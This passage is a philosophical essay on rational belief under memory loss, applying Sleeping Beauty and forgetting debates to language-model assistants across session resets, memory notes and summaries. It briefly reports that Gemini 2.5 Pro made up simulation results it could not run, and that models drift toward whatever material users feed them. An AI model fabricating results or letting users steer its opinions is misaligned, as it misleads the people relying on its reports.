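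Schwarz takes this to show that people read norms of rationality in two ways. As an ideal, a norm describes how an agent's beliefs should actually develop. As a design specification, which he calls an "architectural" norm, it also covers what the agent would have believed if things had gone differently. An agent that meets the specification for conditionalization is generally disposed to conditionalize on whatever it learns. In Three Chests, nobody could build an agent that kept what it learned, because the agent's state on Wednesday is the same wherever the treasure is.

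Nobody could build an agent that followed the historical conception either, since it requires a credence of 1/2 in two cases and nearly 1 in the third. So its defenders can't excuse the predictable rise in credence by saying that perfect retention is unattainable, because their own ideal is unattainable too. Schwarz adds that it isn't even attractive as an ideal.

One could design an agent to keep its beliefs unless somebody interferes. On Wednesday it would be certain of Blue in all three cases, and one might blame any mistake on the tampering. Schwarz prefers an agent that allows for the tampering by staying at 1/3 for each chest, as if it had learned nothing. His agent is more accurate on average, measured by the sum of the squared errors in the three credences. Its total error is 0.67 wherever the treasure is, while an agent that is certain of Blue has an error of 0 one time in three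 and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.33. The drawback is that if the treasure is in the blue chest, Schwarz's agent ignores what it saw even though its memory is perfectly good.

### When a reset is only possible

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) defends accepting this drawback at length. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty learns on Sunday that experimenters will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, reset her, and wake her on Tuesday in exactly the same state. How confident should she be of heads when she wakes?

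The shift rule moves each possibility forward to the next time the agent receives information. On Sunday she is sure that she will next wake on Monday, so under this rule she should be certain on waking that it is Monday and have a credence of 1/2 in heads. This is a problem because, if the coin lands tails, she will wake on Tuesday just as certain that it is Monday.

Schwarz first considers a version in which Beauty knows that the coin has landed tails, so the reset is sure to happen. If she is certain that it is Monday, her squared error is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. If her credence is 1/2, her error is 0.25 on each day. She can't follow the ideal rule on both days, but being undecided on both reduces her total error from 1 to 0.5.

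In the original case, he gives heads and tails their known chances and divides the weight of tails equally between its two awakenings, so heads on Monday gets 1/2, and tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday get 1/4 each. The most accurate credences match these weights, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. If she then learns that it is Monday, only the weights of 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails remain, so her credence in heads should rise to 2/3.

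But if the coin lands heads, Beauty keeps her memories, and she could have followed the ideal rule. Schwarz replies that what is rational can't depend on something that could so easily have been different, such as a coin toss. If it could, we might as well say that Beauty should be certain of heads whenever the coin lands heads. The mere possibility of a reset therefore changes what she should believe. The same reasoning suggests a credence of 1/2 for the mountain traveller, if she has to use the same updating rule on both paths.

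Many philosophers answer 1/3 instead, and Spohn defends that answer. Schwarz agrees that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3 when she wakes. The two coin results and the two days make four equally probable combinations. Being awake rules out heads on Tuesday, and only one of the remaining three is heads. But he thinks she should have a credence of 1/2 anyway, because rational belief needn't match present evidence.

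Schwarz's argument is weakest where it divides the weight of tails between its two awakenings. If each awakening counted in full, all three would have equal weight and the answer would be 1/3. He objects that counting them in full would make people ever more confident, without evidence, of any theory on which they constantly split into copies. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that the defence fails in any case. Suppose Beauty dreams while she is asleep and has a credence of 1/2 in heads. By principles that Schwarz's side accepts, her credence should fall below 1/2 when she is woken and takes account of being woken that day.

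Betting arguments don't settle the question. Schwarz concedes that a bookmaker may be able to exploit a Beauty who answers 1/2, and shows how to exploit one who answers 1/3. On Sunday she would accept a bet that wins her $8 on heads and loses her $7 on tails. On Monday she would accept one that loses her $9 on heads and wins her $6 on tails, so she loses $1 either way. In his view, an agent that might lose its memory can't be perfectly coherent over time and can only limit the harm.

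### Is it irrational to forget?

Williamson has written that "forgetting is not irrational", and Smith calls it some sort of failing, but not a failure of rationality. Schwarz thinks forgetting is irrational, but only in the sense that working on a mathematical problem is, since an ideal agent would already know the answer. It can be sensible for agents with limited capacity to discard information they don't expect to need. He doesn't think this excuses every lapse, and suspects that his own forgetfulness doesn't make the best use of his brain.

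Much of this dispute is about how to describe the memory loss. Hedden calls it unfortunate, Spohn calls it arational and Schwarz calls it a departure from the ideal, but none of them expects an agent to follow a rule it can no longer follow. They can all accept a credence of 0.9 for the assistant whose memory was erased. They disagree about cases like Sleeping Beauty, where the agent's earlier credences still influence its later ones but its present evidence supports different ones.

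### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People often forget their evidence for a belief but keep the belief. In Schwarz's example, a renowned biologist tells you that frogs have three livers, and years later you still believe it but can't remember why. The belief seems as reasonable as ever, which seems to be a problem for evidentialists, since your evidence is apparently gone.

According to Schwarz, Kevin McCain replies that the belief may itself be evidence. If you generally form beliefs about animal anatomy for good reasons, having this one suggests that you once had a good reason for it, and evidence that you had a good reason is itself some evidence for the belief. The reply also reduces the worry that Fickle Frank's changes of mind would justify themselves if beliefs counted as evidence. A belief is good evidence only if the believer's habits make such beliefs likely to be true, and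 Frank's habits don't.

McCain's reply works for a truncated conversation in which the remark "as the server is fine" remains but the inspection log is gone. The assistant can infer that it probably had some grounds for the remark, and give the remark less weight the more time has passed. After full erasure, the assistant has no surviving belief to reason from. The reply also requires an agent to know what it believes. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz describes a traveller who keeps her true belief about the mountains but can't tell by introspection that she has it. He thinks she has knowledge without evidence.

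An agent that uses its surviving beliefs in this way must avoid counting the same evidence twice. If your credence in a claim about frogs is 0.95 because you once heard it from a biologist, noticing that credence is no reason to raise it, because it already takes the biologist's testimony into account.

### When the agent suspects its own reasoning

Schwarz also considers a version in which Beauty wakes on Monday, confident that it is Monday, and only then learns what the experimenters had planned. This gives her reason to suspect that someone has reset her beliefs. Schwarz thinks the suspicion should make her less certain of the day, even if the coin landed heads and her beliefs were never reset. Philosophers call what she has learned higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one's own mind is working.

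Suppose that on Thursday the assistant seems to remember a clean inspection, then learns that there was a 0.3 chance of a memory fault that would have produced this memory whatever the inspection found. With the earlier 2% error rate, it would have the memory with probability 0.986 if the server was sound on Monday and 0.314 if it was broken. Starting from even odds, its credence that the server was broken on Monday should be about 0.24 instead of 0.02. Its credence that the server is broken on Thursday should then be 0.37 before the failed test and about 0.84 after it. An assistant that trusts its memory completely would end up at 0.754, and one with no memory of the inspection at 0.9. In Shangri-La the guardians never fail to plant the memory, so the mountain traveller's memories give her no evidence about which route she took.

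Doubts about present reasoning are harder to put into numbers. Suppose someone proves a theorem and then hears that a drug may have impaired her ability to check proofs. Presumably she should become less confident of the theorem, but the standard theory can't represent this, because it requires certainty in every logical truth from the start. As Schwarz points out, a model of her situation would have to allow some credence in logical impossibilities and explain how an agent with such credences should respond to evidence. The assistant would have the same problem if it suspected an error in the arithmetic that took it from 0.254 to 0.754. It can redo the calculation, preferably by a different method, because whatever caused a mistake the first time may cause the same one again.

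## What stays the same in a language model across a reset

The server example gives the assistant exact credences, such as 0.02 and 0.754. A real assistant produces text, and it isn't obvious what would make one of these numbers its credence. Without an answer to that, it is hard to say which opinions a reset removes and which it leaves in place.

### Reading a credence from a model

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. These are probabilities of words, not of claims about servers. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other, based on how likely the model is to say yes or no when asked "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the answers that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and let ds(p) be the total for answers that dissent. The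 model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose someone asks whether the server is broken, and the model gives a total probability of 0.15 to assenting, 0.45 to dissenting and 0.40 to replies such as "I would need to see the logs". Its credence is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 0.25. This calculation leaves out the evasive replies, which would otherwise make the model's credence in every claim look too low. The measure covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie.

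The definition does not require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat that requirement as a norm that they think applies only to some models. Beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is defective. A model with only its initial training on a large body of text aims instead to predict how such text continues. Since the text contradicts itself, a good predictor may give high credence to both a claim and its negation. Further training that rewards truthful answers gives the model's internal states a new aim, and the accuracy arguments for obeying the laws of probability then apply to the model as they do to people. Assistants such as ChatGPT have had further training of this general kind.

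Hofweber and colleagues conclude that Bayesian updating is not yet a norm for language models, although a model should be coherent after any change to its beliefs. Conditionalization needs evidence, and they don't see what would count as evidence for a language model, which has no perception. On their view, developers who fine-tune or edit a model change its beliefs from outside, and the model isn't responding to reasons.

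This caution seems excessive for an assistant that can run a test and read the result. The result depends on the server's actual state, and the assistant can adjust its answer accordingly, which is all the server example requires. Hofweber and colleagues themselves allow that a suitable connection to the world could give a model evidence.

### Words, probabilities and actions

You could also measure a model's credence by asking it for a number or by watching what it does. If the model has a single degree of belief, all these methods should roughly agree, but often they don't. A review by Steyvers and Peters, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found that the confidence models state is less reliable than the confidence implicit in their token probabilities, and more likely to be too high.

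Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. So a stated "90%" may partly express how ready the model is to give an answer. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often describe their uncertainty accurately but then act as though mistakes hardly matter, even when the penalties are severe. An assistant built on such a model might say that the server is probably broken and still not call an engineer.

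Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a more favourable picture of the best models. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, drawn from three tasks: screening for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could explain all the answers. For highly capable models, a number inferred from the probability questions put the decisions in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, and inferring from decisions to probabilities worked about as well. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. Weaker models did much worse, and many were more reluctant to act when the same choice was presented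 as a bet.

We can therefore reasonably talk about a capable model's credences, at least on yes-or-no questions like whether the server is broken, though any single number it outputs may be inexact.

### One function, many sessions

A model's weights determine a function from contexts to probabilities of outputs. Together with the formula for cr(p), the weights also determine a credence in each claim for each context. This function stays the same when the context changes between Monday and Thursday. The arrangement closely resembles Hedden's replacement for conditionalization, with the weights as the ur-prior and the context as the total present evidence.

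A model with fixed weights satisfies Hedden's Synchronicity, whether or not that is a norm for people, because its opinions on Monday can affect its opinions on Thursday only through the text in Thursday's context. It also keeps the same ur-prior from session to session, as the intermediate norm between Hedden's view and conditionalization requires.

"The assistant's earlier conditional credences" could therefore mean two things. *Trained credences* are fixed in the weights, so the assistant still has them after every reset. They include how likely a failed test is to be a false alarm on build servers in general, and how likely a server is to be broken given a report of a clean inspection three days ago and a failed test today. *Session credences*, such as Monday's 0.155, depend on what the assistant has read and worked out since the session began, and a reset erases them.

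The model's disposition to respond to an inspection therefore survives the reset. If somebody puts the log, the error rates and the transition model back into Thursday's context, the same function should again give about 0.754. This roughly matches Titelbaum's rule, under which a forgetful agent keeps its old opinion as a credence conditional on the information it has lost.

The comparison with an ur-prior is only approximate, because an ur-prior is a single coherent probability function and nothing guarantees that a model's answers in different contexts come from one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 90% with critics and the same film scoring at least 95%. The second can't be more likely than the first. When the models answered in separate chats, they broke the laws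 of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for a Gemma model. Filbry and colleagues think the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across chats. If so, much of an assistant's coherence comes from seeing its earlier answers, which a reset removes.

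A model may also, by chance, reason differently each time it gets the same text. Smolin and Wilder had two models produce several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had followed. So if the assistant got Monday's log back on Thursday, it might give a credence of 0.7 on one run and 0.8 on another. The weights and the context together determine how likely each credence is.

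### Trained credences go stale too

On anything that the training data covered, a reset sends the assistant back to older opinions. In most of that data, "now" means some time before the training cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives September 2024 as the reported cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5. In October 2026, an assistant built on that model would be using information at least two years old, whereas Monday's inspection is three days old on Thursday.

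Suppose a model finishes training with a credence of 0.95 that a certain release of the build software is the latest, and each month there is a 0.1 chance that a newer one replaces it. After 24 months, the credence should be 0.95 × 0.9^24, or about 0.08. An assistant that still answers 0.95 makes the same mistake as one that repeats Monday's 0.155 on Thursday. A user can correct the assistant, but the next reset removes the correction and restores the 0.95.

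To allow for the elapsed time, the assistant needs to know when its training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that published cutoffs are unreliable. A model may have information from a few months after its stated cutoff, and some companies don't publish one. The release date is a safe upper limit because developers rarely change a model's weights after release, although they may add newer information through its instructions.

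The assistant also needs today's date. Developers can supply it, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that a model can report the date it was given without adjusting in other ways. They measured which year a model treats as current by asking it and by examining its grammar. To test grammar, they gave the model phrases such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the past tense was a more likely continuation than the present or future. The implicit current year was the first year for which the past tense was less likely. Across 13 models with only their initial training, that year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average.

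The researchers then stated a different year at the start of the context, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small model that they had trained to use such statements named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Among the other models they tested, a Qwen model did best on tenses, matching the stated year 53.3% of the time, and it named that year every time.

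The experiment shows that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is poor evidence that the model has taken the date into account elsewhere. It doesn't show that a model told that it is October 2026 will treat facts from 2024 as current, because it tested verb tense rather than credences about software, and most of the years it used were far from the training data. A developer would be wise to have the assistant work out explicitly how old its information is and what is likely to have changed.

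### How well models update within a session

The loss of session credences matters more if the assistant formed them well. In an encouraging early study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained small models on an artificial language about orderings. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first, but they became more coherent when the models trained on text they had generated. The models then responded to new evidence roughly as conditionalization requires. They learned by changing their weights, so what they learned would survive a reset, but an assistant in an ordinary session has to learn from its context.

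Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with models of up to about 15 billion parameters that had only their initial training. In one example, a speaker says they prefer reading social observers, which should raise the model's odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The researchers used separate copies of a model to measure its odds before the evidence, its odds afterwards and how strongly it associated the evidence with each author. They then compared the change in the log odds with the change that Bayes' theorem requires.

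The two were correlated in every model, and more strongly in larger ones. The highest correlation was 0.743. But every model changed its odds too little. The best slope for any model in the main table was 0.482, where 1 would be correct. If the assistant updated with that slope, a failed test would multiply the odds that the server was broken by about 2.9 instead of 9, and its credence on Thursday would rise from 0.254 to about 0.50 instead of 0.754. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to how improbable their evidence was as text, so the slope may not apply to other evidence.

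Language models calculate credences much more accurately when they can reason first. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins, giving them all the relevant probabilities and a series of experimental results. Models that had to answer immediately did badly, but recent models that reasoned step by step got almost exactly the right credences in the simpler version of the task. The harder version required a simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this but made up the results when it couldn't run one. When it could run code, it did about as well as an exact Bayesian calculation. The calculations in the server example are much simpler, so a current reasoning model should manage them if given the error rates and the transition model.

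*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update in an approximately Bayesian way but do so less well as an interaction goes on.

Another test can be applied without knowing the right answer. A coherent agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it might have after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property. An agent that expects its credence to go up should already have raised it. On Monday, the assistant expects a failed test with probability 0.116, which would raise its credence to 0.155, and a pass with probability 0.884, which would lower it to about 0.002. The weighted average is 0.02, its present credence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which the models of the time violated this property in simple statistical experiments.

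### Opinions that drift

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far a long session can change a model's opinions. They asked a model for its position on a question, had it take part in a discussion or do some reading, and then asked again. They also gave the model a task in which each available action implied a position, and recorded what it chose. For example, a model asked about a ban on single-use plastics might later have to choose utensils.

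In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and questions about safety. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered survey questions about politics. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Stated position, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated position, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
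|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, the figure for its stated positions rose to 72.7%. Random variation between answers doesn't seem to explain the changes. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng reports that the changes consistently followed the direction of the material, and that more capable models often changed more. All these models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

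Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a good argument should sometimes change an opinion. But Geng and colleagues found signs that the models weren't mainly responding to relevant information. When they removed the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question from some of the conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time. With progressive texts, the rate fell from 70% to 53.4%. These tests were small and their results mixed, so they can't show how much of the drift was unjustified. The predictable direction of the drift is more worrying. If a user can choose the assistant's eventual opinion by choosing what it reads, the user can engage in what Salow calls intentionally biased inquiry.

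A reset removes this drift along with everything the assistant learned. Suppose the assistant starts a session with a credence of 0.5 that the server is broken, inspects the server, and lowers its credence to 0.02. In another session, its credence falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because an engineer keeps insisting that the server is fine, even though the assistant knows the engineer has not checked. A reset returns both credences to 0.5, which loses good information in the first case and corrects a mistake in the second.

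Conservatives have no reason to regret the second reset. The engineer's insistence wasn't relevant by the assistant's earlier standards, so the assistant violated the conservatives' principle when its credence fell to 0.2, and the reset undid the violation.

### One agent or many

When we say that an assistant "loses" or "recovers" an opinion, we assume that the same assistant exists before and after the reset. Smolin and Wilder mention several possible holders of a model's beliefs: the model with its weights, an instance (the model together with a particular context), or something in between, such as a persona. In their experiment, answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another about the same case, but usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning did. This suggests that instances share many beliefs but not all, and Smolin and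 Wilder don't claim to have settled which of these candidates holds the beliefs.

If the model is the agent, then a single agent inspected the server on Monday and had forgotten the inspection by Thursday. Norms for forgetful agents apply, and Titelbaum's rule gives a credence of 0.9 after the failed test. But a company can run many sessions simultaneously. Suppose after Thursday's failed test one session has the inspection log and a credence of 0.754, while another lacks the log and has a credence of 0.9. A single agent would then have two credences in the same dated claim at once, which even philosophers who reject all diachronic norms would call incoherent. A bookmaker could buy a bet from the first session for 0.754 and sell it to the second for 0.9, for a guaranteed profit of 0.146.

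If each session is a separate agent, neither has done anything wrong. They have different evidence, like the physicists at Hedden's conference. Conditionalization applies within each session but not between them, because Monday's opinion belongs to another agent. For Hedden, it makes little difference whether the sessions are one agent or two, because under Impartiality an agent should already treat its own past opinions as it would another person's. The company loses the 0.146 on either view, so it has a practical reason to give both sessions the log.

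Podgorski and Schwarz would ask whether one state of belief develops from another, which doesn't require counting agents. A session whose context was erased doesn't continue Monday's reasoning, but if a user copies a conversation and continues it in five windows, all five do continue the same reasoning. Each should begin with the credences the conversation had reached, and copying alone gives no reason to change them, as Schwarz argues about the copies in his Fission Gamble. This approach suits assistants better than either simple answer because it depends on what each session has inherited, which can range from nothing to a full transcript.

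Dorr's Eternal Coin has an implication for restarted models, though Dorr doesn't draw it himself. If developers restart a model every morning with exactly the same text, which contains no date, the same function receives the same input. The model therefore has the same credences in the same sentences every day, apart from random variation in its reasoning, and so satisfies CONSTANCY, the requirement to keep the same credences in the same indexical sentences. If it also satisfies POSITIVITY and gives the intuitive answer of one half, Dorr's proof implies that it violates UPDATING and will reverse its opinions about particular dates.

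Giving the same answer every day may be defensible for the coin, but it is a mistake for the server. If the assistant reads in the daily text that an inspection has just found the server sound and that a test has now failed, it will answer about 0.155 every day of the year. Adding the dates of the inspection and the test changes the input, so the answer can change too if the model uses the dates to work it out.

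## Using notes from an earlier session as evidence about the present

On Thursday, the assistant opens its memory directory and finds the line "Monday: inspected the server, 2% chance of a fault". The same model wrote the line, but after the reset the assistant has no earlier credences to update. It has to read the line as it would an expert's report, working out who wrote it, when, and on what grounds.

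Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, imagines a detective who examines his clues, concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder, and later reports this to the chief of police without recalling the clues. The chief has some reason to suspect Plum, but he can't reassess clues he hasn't seen. If a new witness comes forward, he can't tell whether the detective has already interviewed her. Barnett argues that memory is not merely testimony from one's former self. Even if he is right about people who remember, an assistant that has only a note is in the chief's position.

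The assistant knows the writer of Monday's notes unusually well and can often guess how Monday's assistant would have reasoned. But the assistant learns little by rereading Monday's reasoning and agreeing with it, since both sessions may make the same mistake.

### Is a note a kind of memory?

One could object that a note is memory held outside the model. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that the mind can extend beyond the body. Their character Otto relies on a notebook, and they claim that the information in it "functions just like the information constituting an ordinary non-occurrent belief" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*). A non-occurrent belief is one that someone has without thinking about it at the time. If the assistant's directory works like Otto's notebook, perhaps the assistant never lost its opinion of the server, and conditionalization still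 applies to it.

*The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, on The Brains Blog, reproduces Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting the contents of Otto's notebook as his beliefs. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he endorsed it in the past. An assistant may well consult its notes all the time, since some software loads them at the start of every session. It is less clear that the assistant ever endorsed them, because a separate summarizer or a colleague may have written them.

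Even if the notes meet every condition, so that the 2% counts as the assistant's own belief, it was a belief about Monday. The assistant still has to work out what it implies about Thursday, as it would with a perfect memory. If the note has no date, endorsing it automatically leads the assistant to treat old information as current. Clark and Chalmers may be right about where the mind ends, but their view doesn't change the answer about the server.

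*Preserving Reasons* (Longworth 2021) defends the related view that someone who accepts what a speaker tells them can come to believe it for the speaker's own reasons. On this view, the assistant on Thursday might have the reasons it had on Monday for thinking that the server was sound then, even if it can't state them. It would still have to decide how strongly those reasons support thinking that the server is sound on Thursday.

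### A note with a date

With the dated note, the assistant can reach the answer it would have given if it had remembered. It projects Monday's 0.02 forward three days to get 0.254, and the failed test raises this to 0.754. This assumes that the assistant trusts the note and has the test's error rates and the transition model. If it thought there was a 0.1 chance that the note was worthless, its credence for Monday would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.068. That becomes 0.279 on Thursday and about 0.78 after the failed test.

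A note of the old conditional credence can be just as useful. Suppose Monday's assistant wrote only "Monday: if a test fails now, 15.5% chance that the server is broken". Applying this figure directly on Thursday would be a mistake. But a failed test multiplies the odds of a broken server by nine, so the assistant can divide Monday's odds of 9 to 49 by nine to get 1 to 49, which is the original probability of 0.02. It can then calculate 0.754 as before. Monday's 15.5% is therefore still good evidence about Thursday if the reader knows its date and how the test works.

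### A note without a date

Now suppose the note contains only "inspected the server, 2% chance of a fault", and the assistant considers it equally likely that the note is 1 day old or 30 days old. After one day the chance that the server is broken is 0.116, and after 30 days it is 0.499. The assistant should average these:

0.5 × 0.116 + 0.5 × 0.499 = 0.308.

After a failed test, its credence should be

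(0.308 × 0.9) / (0.308 × 0.9 + 0.692 × 0.1) = 0.80.

If the assistant had known the date, its answer would have been 0.541 for the recent note and 0.900 for the old one. The failed test also raises the chance that the note is 30 days old from 0.5 to about 0.72, because a failure is more likely if the server has had a month to break.

Averaging the ages instead and treating the note as 15.5 days old would be wrong. The assistant would then start from 0.485 and reach 0.894 after the failure. An inspection loses most of its value as evidence in the first two weeks, so a note of average age is much weaker evidence than a note with an even chance of being fresh.

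The missing date matters because this server's condition changes quickly. If the daily chances of breakage and repair were each 0.001, the server would have a 0.021 chance of being broken after one day and a 0.048 chance after 30. The assistant often wouldn't need to know whether one day or 30 had passed.

### Counting one failure twice

On Thursday the assistant reaches a credence of 0.754, writes "75% broken" in a note, and the session ends. That afternoon a new session reads the note, opens the test log and finds a failure. It multiplies the odds by nine, from about 3.07 to 1 to 27.6 to 1, which gives a credence of about 0.965. But the test has failed only once, and the 75% already included that failure, so the credence should still be 0.754.

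The error grows if the assistant saves its conclusion in every session. If it read "96.5% broken" in a third session and opened the same log, it would reach 0.996, although nobody had run another test. Copies of a note cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant that starts from even odds reads a memory file and a colleague's message about the server, both based on Monday's inspection. If it treated them as two inspections, it would put the chance of a fault on Monday at about 0.0004 instead of 0.02.

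To prevent this, the author should list the evidence behind the number, as in "75% broken, counting Thursday's failed test". The list also lets a reader correct the number later. Suppose the team mentions that it rewrote the test on Wednesday, and that a failure should now only triple the odds. The assistant can divide the odds by nine to remove the test's original effect, then multiply by three, which gives a probability of about 50%. If the note contained only "75% broken", the assistant wouldn't know whether that number already included the test.

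### What to write down

These calculations imply that a useful note contains more than a conclusion.

| What to record | Entry for the server | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A full inspection found no fault | The reader can't reassess the conclusion if inspections prove unreliable |
| Date | Monday 5 October | The reader can't tell how far to move the credence |
| Source | The assistant's own inspection, with the location of the log | The reader may count copies as separate reports |
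| Rate of change | Breaks, or gets repaired, about one day in ten | The reader can't tell whether three days matter |
| Conclusion and what it includes | 2% chance of a fault on Monday, no test results counted | The reader may count the same evidence twice |

The rate of change is the easiest of these to forget. Training gives a model some idea of how fast ordinary things change, such as people's jobs and software releases. But a server that breaks one day in ten is unusual, and in a later session the model would have no reason to expect it.

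Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tests a form with fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and the time at which it held. The form covers much of the table but has no field for the rate of change or the evidence already counted. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants' long-term memory, sensibly requires writers to turn "yesterday" into a calendar date whenever they reliably can, and never to invent one.

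### What summaries leave out

Automatic summaries often drop dates unless the model is told to keep them. In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) had a small Claude model condense parts of long conversations, with instructions to keep facts, causes, decisions and plans. Only 3.05% of dates and other time expressions survived word for word. One summary mentioned a woman's visit to a support group but left out its date, 7 May. When Kyrkewood added a sentence telling the model to preserve dates and times, 62.39% survived, and accuracy on questions about time rose from 15.6% to 47.0%. The rise in accuracy is more convincing evidence than the 3.05% figure, which exaggerates the loss because it counts every paraphrase as a loss. By the same measure, only 8% of names survived.

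*Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A system that kept the original text with timestamps answered 50.2% of questions about time correctly, one that extracted facts into structured records answered 31.2%, and one that relied on summaries answered 7.5%.

A note can also lose information about time through its grammar. Rewriting "I am working at Corvida" as "the user works at Corvida" removes the suggestion that the job may be temporary. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) had three models write notes on pairs of statements that differed only in this verb form. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the "is working" form to the plain present and left the matching plain statement alone. The reverse never happened. mem0, a product that stores facts from conversations for later sessions, removed "for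 now" from 91 of 128 notes, though it usually kept a date.

Losing "for now" from a note matters only if the assistant reading it would have heeded the phrase, and the evidence on that is mixed. In one planned test, GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of notes that said "works" and 40% of notes that said "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, another model showed the opposite, and the rest showed none. In a different task, models went on using 59 or 60 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed, and better notes won't help an assistant that ignores end dates.

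Summaries can also make a doubtful claim sound certain. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, on conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an administrator. Both products updated their records when a later message in the same conversation said she had lost the role. When she lost it somewhere the system couldn't see, both still stored it as a plain fact that she was an administrator. A model that decided on her requests then wrongly granted 69% of them with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, though there were only 16 requests in each condition. As with the server that breaks on Wednesday, the note was correct when written, and nothing that reached the assistant contradicted it.

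A hedge's wording and format both affect whether it survives summarization. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) finds that summaries of Japanese videos mainly lost conversational hedges, while more formal expressions of doubt largely remained. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote the same 60 claims with their doubts either in labelled fields or in brackets, then had models compress them severely. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubts in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. Labels are worth using, but a summary limited to a few words can still lose the doubts they mark.

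Notes sometimes omit their source by design. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes an instruction, modelled on mem0, to write one concise sentence per memory and not to add information about where it came from. An assistant that followed this instruction on Monday might write "The server is sound", which is the least useful note in the example.

### When later evidence silently overturns a note

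News that seems to be about another subject can be a sign that even a good note is out of date. Suppose an engineer mentions on Wednesday that the machine room flooded. She says nothing about the server, but an assistant that reads her message should become much less confident that the findings of Monday's inspection still hold.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. In half of the test, the new message concerns the same matter as the old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half it has a knock-on effect, as with the leg. Each scenario comes with three questions, 1,200 in all:

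- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question that assumes the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An ordinary task that depends on the new fact, such as planning this week's commute.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the same-matter scenarios before the slash and the knock-on scenarios after it.

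| System | Direct question | Assumes the old fact | Ordinary task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
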